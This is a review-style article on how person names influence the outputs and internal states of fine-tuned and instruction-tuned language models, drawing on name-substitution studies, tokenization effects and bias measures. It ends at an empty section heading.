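# How names affect fine-tuned language models from the inside: evidence from embeddings and neuron activations

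## What name sensitivity is and where a name sits inside a fine-tuned transformer

Name sensitivity is a change in a language model's output caused by replacing one person's name with another while the rest of the text stays the same. Researchers measure it by name substitution, in which they put many names into the same template and compare the outputs. The design is older than language models. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, cite a classic hiring study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which applicants with White-associated names received roughly 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with Black-associated names. Researchers can't observe an employer's reasons for not calling back, but when a language model's weights are available, they can record every number the model computes between the name and the answer, and change those numbers to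 see the effect.

In a typical question from the early work, Alice goes to the doctor for a routine checkup and hears that she needs rest. What will she want to do next: call the doctor, finish all her projects and postpone the rest, or take time off from work? The expected answer is time off from work, and it stays the same when James replaces Alice and "he" replaces "she". *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023), the central study on this subject, uses this template. It builds its templates from Social IQa, a set of 37,588 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, which Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *SocialIQA*.

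### The path of a name through the model

Jeoung and colleagues tested GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, which are all transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Some names stay whole and others are split into several tokens. In Nayeem and Rafiei's example, *Emily* may be a single token while *Emilee* becomes *Emi* and *lee*. The split also depends on the model. An and Rudinger (2023) note in *Nichelle and Nancy* that BERT keeps *Nancy* whole, whereas GPT-2 and RoBERTa split it into *N* and *ancy*.

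Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of learned numbers. The model looks up this row, called the token embedding, which is the same for *Alice* in every sentence. In the smaller version of BERT, each embedding holds 768 numbers. GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Before the first layer, the Alice and James versions of the question differ only at the name and its pronouns. Every later difference between the two runs comes from those positions.

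The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors at all token positions. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each part adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the original embedding of *Alice* remains one term in a sum that also includes what the layers have added from the context.

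Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head computes a "query" vector for the position it is updating and a "key" and a "value" vector for each position it can draw on. The more closely the query matches a position's key, the more weight that position's value gets, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the hidden state. The vector at "rest" can thus pick up information about who needs it. GPT-2 allows a position to draw only on itself and earlier positions, while BERT and RoBERTa draw on both sides. The doctor's advice comes after the first mention of Alice, so it can affect the hidden state at that mention in BERT but not in GPT-2. Two studies that compare "the hidden state of a name" may therefore be comparing different things.

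The feed-forward part moves nothing between positions. It transforms the vector at each position separately:

FeedForward(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the hidden state to a much longer vector, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the long middle vector is the activation of one neuron, a single number at each token position. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that *neuron* can refer to any single dimension of any activation, but the studies of names mostly use the word for these feed-forward units. One neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so a high activation on *Alice* does not make a unit an "Alice neuron".

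The output layer comes last. In the setup of Sap and colleagues, the model processes the context, the question and one candidate answer as a single text with a special classifier token, and repeats this for each of the three candidates. A small added network turns the hidden state at the classifier token into a score, and the candidate with the highest score is the model's answer. Jeoung and colleagues likewise put a linear layer on top of each model to choose among the options. Because the score is computed from a different position than the name's, two names can have very different hidden states at their own positions and still produce the same answer, if attention carries little of that difference to the position the output layer uses.

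### Task fine-tuning and instruction tuning

All these models are first pretrained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming tokens. Task fine-tuning then continues the training on one labelled task. Sap and colleagues adjusted the pretrained weights on about 33,000 training questions and trained the added classifier from scratch. Fine-tuning like this can change anything from the embedding table to the final score, but its objective concerns only choosing the right answer out of three. A model is penalised for treating Alice and James differently only when the difference leads to a wrong answer. If a name's token never occurs in the training questions, they don't correct its embedding, which stays much as pretraining left it even though the layers that process it have changed.

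Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on instructions from many tasks with suitable responses. Developers often follow it with preference tuning, in which each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating models for reasoning, calls a model with only pretraining a base model and one with this further training an instruct model. An instruct model's output layer still scores every token in the vocabulary, so the model answers in running text. Changing a name can therefore change the tone of the answer or the strength of a recommendation, whereas in a task-fine-tuned model it could only change which option the model picks.

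How deeply instruction tuning changes a model is less settled. According to work reviewed in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), it mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic words, while the knowledge in the answers comes from the untuned model. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) finds that the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B differ in the later layers, and only on instruction-style inputs. Other work, cited in *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), describes changes to attention heads and a rotation of feed-forward representations, and interprets these as deeper than a change of format.

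*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, giving three pairs of base and instruct models prompts that contradict a fact the model has stored. The attention heads that mattered most were largely the same before and after tuning, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, but tuning changed how strongly those heads acted. If names behave like stored facts, associations from pretraining would survive instruction tuning, with more or less influence on the output. This is a guess, because the prompts dealt with facts such as which sport an athlete plays, not with what a name suggests about its bearer. Most recent studies of names use instruction-tuned models, while the early ones used task fine-tuning, so a finding from one group needs to be tested in the other.

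### What a name carries

Names distinguish the people in a story. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". To answer who loves pie, a model has to link each food to the right person. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) describes one way models do this, which is to add matching marker vectors, or "binding IDs", to the hidden states of a person and of whatever belongs to that person. The name James works as well as Alice here, as long as nobody else in the story is called James. A model that used names only as labels would show no name sensitivity.

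Names also associate people with groups. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) explains that naming customs tend to record what a community finds important, such as sex, religion or descent. South Indian names, for example, often indicate caste. These associations vary by place and change over time. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany, while Alex has no clear gender in the United States. A model learns whichever association is most common in its training text and may wrongly apply it to a particular person.

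The researchers' own lists of names have the same weakness. Gautam and colleagues cite a comparison that checked tools for inferring gender or race from names against people's descriptions of themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. In a study, "Black female names" can mean only names that some register links mostly with Black women.

Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, say that a model grounds a given name when it treats the name as a reference to one prominent person. They identify grounding by a high probability for that person's surname directly after the given name, as with Trump after Donald. Grounding is appropriate in a sentence that opens with a CNN report, but not in one where the speaker introduces a best friend.

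Substituting one name for another usually changes several of these things at once. Replacing Hillary with Emilee removes the association with a famous person and probably lowers the age the name suggests. It may also add a token, and Emilee is rarer in the population and very likely in the training text too. Jeoung and colleagues took their name frequencies from 139 years of U.S. baby-name records, which count people rather than occurrences in the training text. An experimenter cannot tell from one changed answer which of these differences caused it, so the better designs hold some of them fixed while varying another.

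### When the answer should depend on the name

Jeoung and colleagues assume that a model's reasoning about Alice should not differ from its reasoning about James. This is a good assumption for Social IQa because the names in its questions are arbitrary. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers start with events such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" and fill in a name. An and Rudinger write that changing the name should leave the best answer the same in most or all cases.

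Pronouns account for some of the exceptions. In one of the original questions, Remy gives Skylar, the concierge, her account so that she can check into the hotel. If Remy is changed to James but "she" is kept, the person checking in appears to be Skylar. Jeoung and colleagues therefore include slots for pronouns as well as names in their templates, and they analyze the effect of a changed pronoun separately from the effect of the name.

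Outside such stories, the assumption can fail completely. An and Rudinger give the example of a system that answers factual questions, which should return 1723 as Adam Smith's year of birth and 1894 as Bessie Smith's.

The problem is harder when groups differ. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a fair model must sometimes treat groups differently. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, and a model that ignores this gets the law wrong. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) likewise warns that rigidly identical treatment can lead to serious factual errors. Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, whose right answers depend on values that the test's makers should state openly.

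Their examples mention the group in the question, however, and a name is much weaker evidence than an explicit mention. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023), a study of what people expect from text-generating systems, one participant remarked that a name's ethnic origin does not show that its bearer grew up with that background. In the part of the study about names, 39.3% of participants thought a system should never infer gender from a name, while others preferred replies that assumed a gender. When people disagree about the right behaviour, it is hard to call a changed output an error. The Social IQa templates avoid most of this difficulty, which is a good reason to use them, but it also means they cover only the easy cases.

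### Four questions for the evidence

Name substitution tests whether changing a name changes the model's output, without requiring a look inside the model. The test needs many names and templates, because a single flipped answer may come from a question on which the model was already nearly evenly split between answers.

Any two names differ inside the model in a trivial sense, since even *Alice* and *James* have different embeddings before the first layer. The more useful question is whether hidden states or neuron activations differ systematically, for instance between common and rare names, and in which layers. One tool for testing this is the probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a property, such as the gender associated with a name, from a hidden state. Barez and colleagues accept a successful probe as evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.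 They also don't accept a failed probe as proof that the information is missing.

To find out whether the model uses information about a name, researchers have to intervene in its computation. Activation patching copies an activation from the run with James into the run with Alice and checks whether the answer moves towards the one for James. Ablation switches off a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the space of hidden states and measures what changes. Jeoung and colleagues compared embeddings and neuron activations but did not alter them, so the evidence on this question has to come from later work.

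*How much of the output change does it explain?* A component can have a real effect and still account for little of the difference between two names. Barez and colleagues describe a measure for this which, for one pair of names, comes to

recovery = (M_patched − M_Alice) / (M_James − M_Alice)

where M is some number read from the output, such as the score of the correct answer minus that of its closest rival. Suppose M is 2.0 for Alice and 1.0 for James, and that patching one layer brings the Alice run down to 1.25. The recovery is 0.75, so the patch reproduces three quarters of the difference. The fraction becomes unstable when the two names give nearly the same output, because the denominator is then close to zero, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. For names this is a practical nuisance: a template on which Alice and James score almost alike can produce a very large recovery value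 out of a negligible difference.

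## Name-substitution experiments on fine-tuned models

Shwartz and colleagues ran an early name-substitution experiment on models fine-tuned for specific tasks in 2020. They had seen pretrained models complete "Donald" with "Trump" and wanted to know whether such associations still affect answers after fine-tuning. They wrote 26 question templates about two people, filled them with pairs of same-gender names, and counted how often the answer changed when they swapped the two names.

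Models fine-tuned on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, changed their answer in 7.3% to 15.7% of name swaps. On the five most affected templates, RoBERTa-base changed its answer about half the time. Famous names caused many of the changes: 34.6% of swaps involving Hillary changed RoBERTa-large's answer. When RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two candidates a sentence refers to, only 2.5% of swaps changed its answer. Extra training on school reading exams lowered this to 0.2%. Shwartz and colleagues speculate that Winogrande helps because its training questions use so many names generically. But the Winogrande model also got more of the templates right (90.5% against 82.2%), which could explain part of the gap, since a model with fewer doubtful answers has fewer to change.

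All the names in this experiment were common or famous. Shwartz and colleagues wrote that it was equally important to ask how models handle very uncommon names, because any effect there would fall mostly on members of minority groups. Three years later, Jeoung and colleagues studied mainly that question.

### Common and rare names in the same questions

To make their templates, Jeoung and colleagues ran a coreference tool, which finds the names and pronouns that refer to the same person, on the Social IQa questions. They then replaced each name and its pronouns with slots. The tool scores about 80 out of 100 on a standard test, so a few templates probably have a slot in the wrong place.

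They filled the slots from lists based on U.S. baby-name records. One list has the 200 most frequent names over all years, and another has the 200 least frequent. They also compared male with female names, putting names recorded for both sexes, such as Lee, in both lists. The four rare names they give as examples are Andrine, Leuven, Navajo and Windfield. Leuven is also a Belgian city and Navajo a Native American people, so the rare list differs from the common one in more than frequency.

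Jeoung and colleagues trained GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa for ten epochs, or passes through the training questions. They tested the models at epoch 0, which they label "not fine-tuned", and at epoch 10. They used two measures of what they call the direct effect, the difference in results between two lists of names on the same templates.

The accuracy measure counts wrong answers and expresses the difference between the lists as a proportion:

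accuracy effect = (errors with common names − errors with rare names) / errors with rare names

The other measure is agreement. Jeoung and colleagues introduced it because many real questions have no single correct answer, and because an error count does not show whether the wrong answers are all the same or scattered. For a list of N names, of which n₁, n₂ and n₃ lead the model to the first, second and third option,

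agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + n₃(n₃ − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

This is the probability that two different names, drawn at random from the list, get the same answer. Suppose that on one template 180 of the 200 common names lead to option (c), 15 to (a) and 5 to (b). Then

agreement = (180 × 179 + 15 × 14 + 5 × 4) / (200 × 199) = 32,450 / 39,800 = 0.815

If the 200 rare names divide 160, 30 and 10 on the same template, then

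agreement = (160 × 159 + 30 × 29 + 10 × 9) / (200 × 199) = 26,400 / 39,800 = 0.663

The agreement effect is again a proportion, (0.815 − 0.663) / 0.663, or about 23%. A positive number means that the model's answers are more consistent for common names. Jeoung and colleagues describe the score as running from 0 to 1, but with 200 names and three options it cannot fall below 0.33, the value for an even split. The score also does not depend on which option is correct, so it would still be 0.815 if the model gave the same wrong answer for 180 names.

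### What remained after fine-tuning

The table gives the effect of name frequency on each model. An asterisk marks a difference with a p-value below 0.05.

| Common against rare names | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy effect, epoch 0 | not significant | 0.258* | not significant |
| Accuracy effect, epoch 10 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Agreement effect, epoch 0 | about 0 | 0.058* | 0.048* |
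| Agreement effect, epoch 10 | 0.013* | 0.022* | 0.012* |

After fine-tuning, the three models made practically the same number of errors with common and rare names. Their answers for rare names were still slightly more scattered, by 1.2% to 2.2%. Results for male and female names did not differ significantly on either measure, before or after fine-tuning.

This effect is small. In the example above, moving one name out of the majority, from 180/15/5 to 179/16/5, lowers agreement by 1%, and moving two lowers it by 2%. The measured effect is therefore about what one would see if one or two more names in every 200 got something other than the usual answer when the names are rare. The average may also hide an uneven pattern. It would still be about 2% if one template in ten had the 23% difference of the worked example and the others had none.

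The statistical support is uneven too. There are twelve agreement comparisons on fine-tuned models (four pairs of lists on each of three models), so a strict (Bonferroni) correction requires a p-value below about 0.004. BERT's result meets this threshold, with p below 0.001, but GPT-2's and RoBERTa's, both at 0.02, do not. These two results are more credible because all three models differ in the same direction and the gap was present through most of the training. RoBERTa's gap varied in size from epoch to epoch, but its agreement was always higher for common names. Accuracy rose over the epochs, but the frequency effect did not shrink to match, so more training of the same kind would probably not have removed it.

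Rare names scatter the answers without adding errors. This is possible because scatter lowers accuracy only where the majority answer is right. Suppose that on one template, where the model usually chooses the correct option, it makes 20 errors with common names and 40 with rare ones. On another, where it usually chooses a wrong option, it answers correctly for 15 of 200 common names and 30 of 200 rare ones, making 185 and 170 errors. Over both templates, the totals are 205 errors with common names and 210 with rare ones. In other work, these three models answer 60% to 70% of Social IQa questions correctly, so they have plenty of templates of both kinds.

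The epoch 0 results are much harder to interpret because the added output layer does not come from pretraining, and its weights are normally random until fine-tuning begins. Jeoung and colleagues don't describe the layer's state at epoch 0. An appendix correlates accuracy with effect size across the saved checkpoints, and the p-values are consistent with eleven checkpoints. Ten epochs of fine-tuning yield ten checkpoints, so the eleventh is most likely the model before fine-tuning.

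If that is right, the upper row of each pair in the table shows the pretrained model's hidden states after random weights have turned them into scores, not how the model reasons about people. A significant effect there still implies that name frequency changes those hidden states, but the effect's size and direction would depend on the random weights. The BERT figure looks like an example of this. By the definition above, 0.258 means 26% *more* errors with common names than with rare ones, the reverse of what unfamiliarity with rare names would produce. The claim that fine-tuning removed an accuracy effect is therefore weak. A fairer baseline would freeze the pretrained weights and train only the new layer.

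### Pronouns and mediation

Changing Alice to James normally changes "she" to "he" as well. Jeoung and colleagues drew a causal graph in which the name affects the prediction both directly and through the pronoun. To measure the effect through the pronoun, which they call the indirect effect, they kept the name fixed and swapped the pronouns, as in a story about Pat told once with "he" and once with "she".

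After fine-tuning, this effect was between 0.051 and 0.079 for female names and between 0.018 and 0.026 for male names. Jeoung and colleagues report no significance tests for these numbers and don't specify which of their two measures they used, so comparing the numbers with the frequency effect would be unsafe. The gap between female and male names is still large, and it is similar in all three models. Part of the gap may come from how the model interprets the pronoun. When a story about Alice continues with "he", a reader may reasonably conclude that "he" refers to someone else.

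Jeoung and colleagues take the terms *direct* and *indirect effect* from Judea Pearl, whose work on causal inference defines them precisely. Write Y(n, p) for the model's output with name n and pronoun p, and P(n) for the pronoun that goes with n. For a change from Alice to James, Pearl's natural indirect effect is

Y(Alice, P(James)) − Y(Alice, P(Alice))

For the pair Alice and James, the pronoun swap of Jeoung and colleagues keeps the name Alice and changes only the pronoun, to the one that would have gone with James. It therefore measures exactly the part of the name's effect that passes through the pronoun. However, the link from name to pronoun comes from English usage and from the experimenter who fills in the template. The model receives both words as input and produces neither, so the result does not describe a process inside the model.

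The frequency comparison does not fit Pearl's definition, because replacing a common name with a rare name of the same gender leaves the pronoun unchanged, so frequency has no indirect effect through pronouns. Jeoung and colleagues' figures for common and rare names are better described as the model's sensitivity to pronouns, averaged over the names in each list. They also call the pronoun a potential confounder, but a confounder influences both the cause and the outcome, and the pronoun does not influence which name a person has.

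The direct effect of gender has a similar problem. Measuring it should involve comparing Alice with James while the pronoun stays "she", but the intervention as Jeoung and colleagues write it changes the name and pronouns together, which gives the total effect. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that rank emergency patients by urgency, changes the name and the stated gender separately. One of its tests changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, also a name associated with Black women, and keeps the stated gender the same.

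### Separating race, gender and token count

Alice and Andrine differ in more than frequency. An and Rudinger wanted to separate the effect of the demographic group a name suggests from the effect of how many tokens it has. The two are correlated because tokenizers are more likely to keep White and male names whole. They sorted names into 24 groups by race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), gender, and whether BERT's tokenizer produces one, two or three tokens. Each group had 30 names, except that they found only 7 suitable Asian male names and 19 suitable Asian female names with three tokens, which made the total 686.

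An and Rudinger took their method from *SODAPOP*, which An, Li and colleagues (2022) developed to find stereotypes that nobody had thought to test for. It starts from 50 Social IQa questions. A language model rewrites the correct answer to each question into many wrong answers, or distractors, with different words in them. An and Rudinger ended up with 4.84 million questions. They pooled the distractors generated for different names, so that no name was tested only on distractors written for it. Then they recorded which distractors a fine-tuned model chose over the correct answer.

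For a word w and a name n, the success rate is

SR(w, n) = P(the model picks the distractor | the distractor contains w and the story contains n)

In the paper's example, the name Nichelle appeared with 5,457 distractors containing the word "violent", and the model wrongly chose 183 of them. That is a success rate of 3.35%, although the paper prints 3.28%. For BERT, repeating this calculation for every word that occurs often enough gives each name a list of 736 success rates, called its success-rate vector. Two names that the model treats alike should have nearly the same vector.

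To compare two groups of names, An and Rudinger averaged three randomly chosen vectors from each group to get its centre. They then matched every name to the nearer centre and counted how many were assigned to their own group. If the model treated the groups alike, about half would be. The count includes the names used to place the centres, which pushes the result slightly above half even for meaningless groups. A permutation test corrects for this. It pools the names and splits them at random 10,000 times into two groups of the original sizes, repeating the whole procedure for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a higher count than the real one.

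In BERT, the vectors for nearly all pairs of name groups were almost perfectly separable, with p below 0.001. Single-token names of Black women and White women separated completely, so race affects the vectors even when gender and token count are the same. Single-token names of White men and White women separated with more than 80% accuracy. Names from the same demographic group but with different numbers of tokens also separated. One exception was that the vectors for single-token names of Asian men and Asian women were indistinguishable.

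RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same tendencies less strongly. An and Rudinger suspect that the models' different tokenizer and differences in pretraining explain this. The smaller groups of names may also have contributed. Only 8 Hispanic female and 9 Hispanic male names in the source were single tokens with that tokenizer, too few for a reliable test.

The design does not control for how frequent the names are. Single-token names appear more often in the text that BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on, so part of the effect of token count may be due to familiarity. Separability also does not measure how large a difference is. Two groups can separate perfectly while hardly any answers change, if their success rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point but do so reliably over hundreds of words.

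### Why only one of the studies found a gender effect

Both studies fine-tuned the same three kinds of model on the same dataset. An and Rudinger found clear effects of gender while Jeoung and colleagues found none, mainly because the two studies measured different things.

Agreement compares names only within a list, so it can miss differences between lists. If a model answers (a) for all 200 male names and (c) for all 200 female names, the gender effect on that template is as strong as possible, yet both lists have an agreement of 1 and the difference between them is zero. Accuracy would differ between the lists on this template if (a) or (c) were correct. But if female names did better on some templates and male names on others, the average difference over all templates would again be close to zero. Stereotypes tend to produce this pattern, because a model that associates women with caring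 and men with ambition gains accuracy on some questions and loses it on others. Success-rate vectors keep each word separate, so such differences don't cancel.

The studies also used different answer choices and names. Jeoung and colleagues used the three answers that come with each Social IQa question, few of which are about stereotypes. An and Rudinger generated a huge number of distractors, many containing words for a person's character, such as "violent" or "quiet", so associations between names and character had many more chances to appear. Their names were also more clearly tied to one group. They assigned each name to the gender of most of its bearers in the records, whereas Jeoung and colleagues' lists overlapped.

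Jeoung and colleagues found no gender effect, meaning that a name's gender did not, on average, reduce the models' accuracy or the agreement among their predictions for names of the same gender. This does not show that the models treat Alice and James alike. Measuring agreement can detect the frequency effect they found, because the models' predictions vary from one rare name to another. They did not test race.

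### Whether more names in the training data would help

In the Social IQa training questions, 97% of name occurrences come from the most frequent tenth of U.S. first names. Jeoung and colleagues concluded that more diverse names in the training data could reduce the scatter, but they did not train a model to test this.

An and Rudinger tested a method very close to counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training examples in which only the names differ and the correct answer stays the same. They detected the names in each Social IQa question and replaced them with names from their 24 groups, so that every group and every name length in tokens occurred about equally often. This made the training set 16 times as large. A BERT model fine-tuned on it for one epoch still separated nearly all the groups.

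The researchers designed this experiment to test where the effect comes from. If fine-tuning created the associations, balancing the fine-tuning data should have largely removed them. It didn't, so the researchers attribute the associations mainly to pretraining. The replacement names came from the groups they later tested, so the result can't be explained by names being absent from the fine-tuning data.

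There are two reasons for caution. The first is again the measure, which would not have revealed whether augmentation made the differences between groups much smaller but left them just as separable. The scatter among rare names, which concerned Jeoung and colleagues, could also have shrunk, but nobody computed agreement for the augmented model. The second reason is that augmentation teaches the model that the same answer is correct for Nichelle and for Nancy, but the training objective doesn't directly penalise a difference between the two scores. A distractor with "violent" in it may still score higher for Nichelle than for Nancy with little effect on the training loss, as long as the correct answer usually scores highest.

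Shwartz and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning data can matter, since the same pretrained model changed its answers far less often after fine-tuning on Winogrande than on SQuAD. For other tasks, the fine-tuning data may even teach an association. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a collection of online biographies in which 85% of the paralegals are women, compared with 38% of the attorneys. Relying on gender therefore helps a model tell the two occupations apart in this collection. The names in Social IQa are arbitrary, so relying on them doesn't help in the same way, which makes An and Rudinger's explanation more plausible for that dataset than for fine-tuning in general.

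Later methods change the training objective as well as the data. The doctoral dissertation *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (An, 2025) reports that several established methods leave BERT treating names differently, including augmentation, stronger dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and the removal of gender or race information from the hidden states. It proposes consistency-guided fine-tuning, which combines augmentation with an extra term in the training loss. This term rewards the model for giving the same prediction when only the first name in a prompt changes.

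An tested consistency-guided fine-tuning on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had to predict a person's occupation from a biography. The main measure is the correlation, across many names, between how female a name is and how often the model recognises members of an occupation under that name, with zero as the ideal. In a related experiment with Llama 3.1, which used 470 names and 28 occupations, the correlation was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors, meaning that the model recognised dietitians more often under women's names and pastors more often under men's. Consistency-guided fine-tuning brought such correlations closer to zero than the other methods did. One or two epochs were enough, and accuracy in predicting occupations rose slightly.

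The improvement carried over to first names that An had left out of training. It was usually weaker for occupations left out of training, though dietitian was an exception. Results on two general tests of stereotyping were mixed. The model seems to have learned to disregard names when predicting these occupations, but may well have kept the associations themselves. That is still more than augmentation achieved on Social IQa, though the two results come from different models, tasks and measures.

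### Name substitution in instruction-tuned models

In a study from An's dissertation, five instruction-tuned models wrote more than two million emails telling job applicants whether they had been accepted. The prompts did not specify the decision, so the models had to choose. In many settings White applicants were accepted more often than Hispanic ones, but the ranking of the groups varied with the wording of the prompt, the job and the stated qualifications.

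*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports one of the largest recent audits. Between January and March 2026, 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about the people in 211 short biographies. The 39 questions covered traits such as intelligence and warmth. Each comparison paired a White-associated name with an Arab-, Asian-, Black- or Hispanic-associated name of the same gender. The models gave about four million answers in total.

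The differences were mostly small and in line with stereotypes. Models called people with Asian names intelligent 4.3 percentage points more often than people with White names, and confident 3.6 points less often. They called people with Black names self-disciplined 6 points less often. Contrary to stereotype, all 19 models rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable, by 7.6 and 3.1 points. Törnberg attributes this to developers overcorrecting when they trained models against the best-known form of discrimination, but the study did not test this explanation.

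Of 2,964 combinations of model, group and question, 116 were significant after correction for multiple testing. Törnberg relies heavily on how many models show an effect in the same direction, often 17 or 18 out of 19. But all the models were given the same biographies and the same 200 names, so they are not 19 independent confirmations. The names were also far from typical, since Törnberg selected those that an embedding model placed closest to one group and furthest from the others.

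Dialect had much larger effects than names. The rate at which models judged the same content professional in tone fell by 77 points when it was written in African American Vernacular English instead of Standard American English. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that names were sometimes the weaker cue. They gave models identical résumés with either a gendered name or a neutral name followed by pronouns, such as "(she/her)". In two of the models, the gender gap in recommended pay was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. Across all models, women were 14% more likely to be hired, but most models offered them slightly less pay. The models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

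Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, reversed the task. Five small instruction-tuned models had to choose which of two names fits a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". The order of the names had the largest effect, with the odds of choosing the first name 2.5 to 22 times those of choosing the second, depending on the model. Gender came next, followed by age, popularity and race. The number of tokens in a name had no visible influence. This appears to contradict An and Rudinger, but they found a difference for heavily split names. All the names in this study came from the 500 most popular of their decade, and few of those are heavily split.

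The strong effect of order shows that language models react to changes that should not matter. A changed answer after a name swap may reflect this general sensitivity rather than anything specific to the name. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that changing a patient's gender in a medical case altered the model's answer about 15% of the time, but rephrasing one sentence did so almost as often. The paper also repeated an earlier test for racial bias in pain treatment. It found five significant differences between groups, and the comparison edits produced a corresponding difference of significant size for four of them.

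The flip rates of Shwartz and colleagues are difficult to interpret because they have no comparison with an irrelevant edit. The agreement measure of Jeoung and colleagues is easier to interpret because it compares the scatter among rare names with the scatter among common names, and ordinary instability affects both. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of a search model, includes comparisons with irrelevant edits. Besides swapping Emily with Lakisha, it swaps "dedicated" with "committed" and Harvard with Stanford, and replaces Emily with invented strings such as Zephyrox. It also includes pairs of names from the same group and pairs matched for frequency.

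The effect of a name can disappear under strict controls. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and tested job applications, loan applications and medical cases that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants made about as much difference as the demographic group. The same paper cites a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different signals for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways. A result obtained with names may therefore not hold when a prompt states the group explicitly.

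Vohra and Ravikiran's result is compatible with Törnberg's. A difference of a few percentage points between names chosen to be as distinctive as possible can be statistically significant across four million answers but missed in a smaller test with ordinary names. The choice of names and questions therefore matters for research on the model's internals, because many pairs of names will produce no difference in output for an internal mechanism to explain.

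## How splitting a name into several tokens carries through the model

Replacing Emily with Emilee, which most readers would see as the same name, can replace a single token with several. A difference in the model's answers could then come from splitting the name alone.

### How a name ends up whole or split

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by running an algorithm on a large collection of text. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which GPT-2 and RoBERTa use, starts with single characters. At each step it finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, merges the two and adds the result to the vocabulary. It stops at a vocabulary size that the developers chose in advance. BERT's algorithm, WordPiece, also merges pairs but ranks them differently. In simplified notation, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, give the two criteria as

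BPE: score(x, y) = count(xy)

WordPiece: score(x, y) = count(xy) / [count(x) × count(y)]

Suppose Emily occurs 1,000 times in the text and Emilee 5 times, and earlier steps have produced the pieces *Emi*, *ly* and *lee*. BPE scores the merge of *Emi* and *ly* at 1,000 and the merge of *Emi* and *lee* at 5. If the vocabulary fills up when the most frequent remaining pair occurs 100 times, Emily is one token and Emilee is two. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) simplifies this process to a rule that a string becomes a token if its frequency exceeds a cutoff that depends on the vocabulary size.

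A name's frequency in the tokenizer's training text affects whether it gets a single token. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) notes that this text often correlates with the model's pretraining text, but the two can differ. According to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Llama 3's tokenizer takes its first 100,000 merges directly from GPT-3.5's. Whether Llama 3 has a single token for a name therefore depends largely on the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer.

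An and Rudinger counted how often 608 names appeared in text that BERT and RoBERTa saw in pretraining, and found that split names were rarer on average than single-token names, however many pieces they had. Single-token names are also more often White and male, so a difference in results between a list of mostly White names and a list of mostly Black names could come from demographic association, frequency, splitting or some mixture.

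An and Rudinger still found differences between groups after controlling for the number of tokens, which removes one of these candidates. The search-model audit in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* found a similar result. The model's tokenizer splits 44 of the 60 names. Race and gender together accounted for 35% of the variation in how names affected the score through function words such as "who" and "is", and 33% after adjusting for the number of tokens. Random labels would account for about 12%, so splitting explains only a small part of the group pattern in that model.

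### How the pieces come back together

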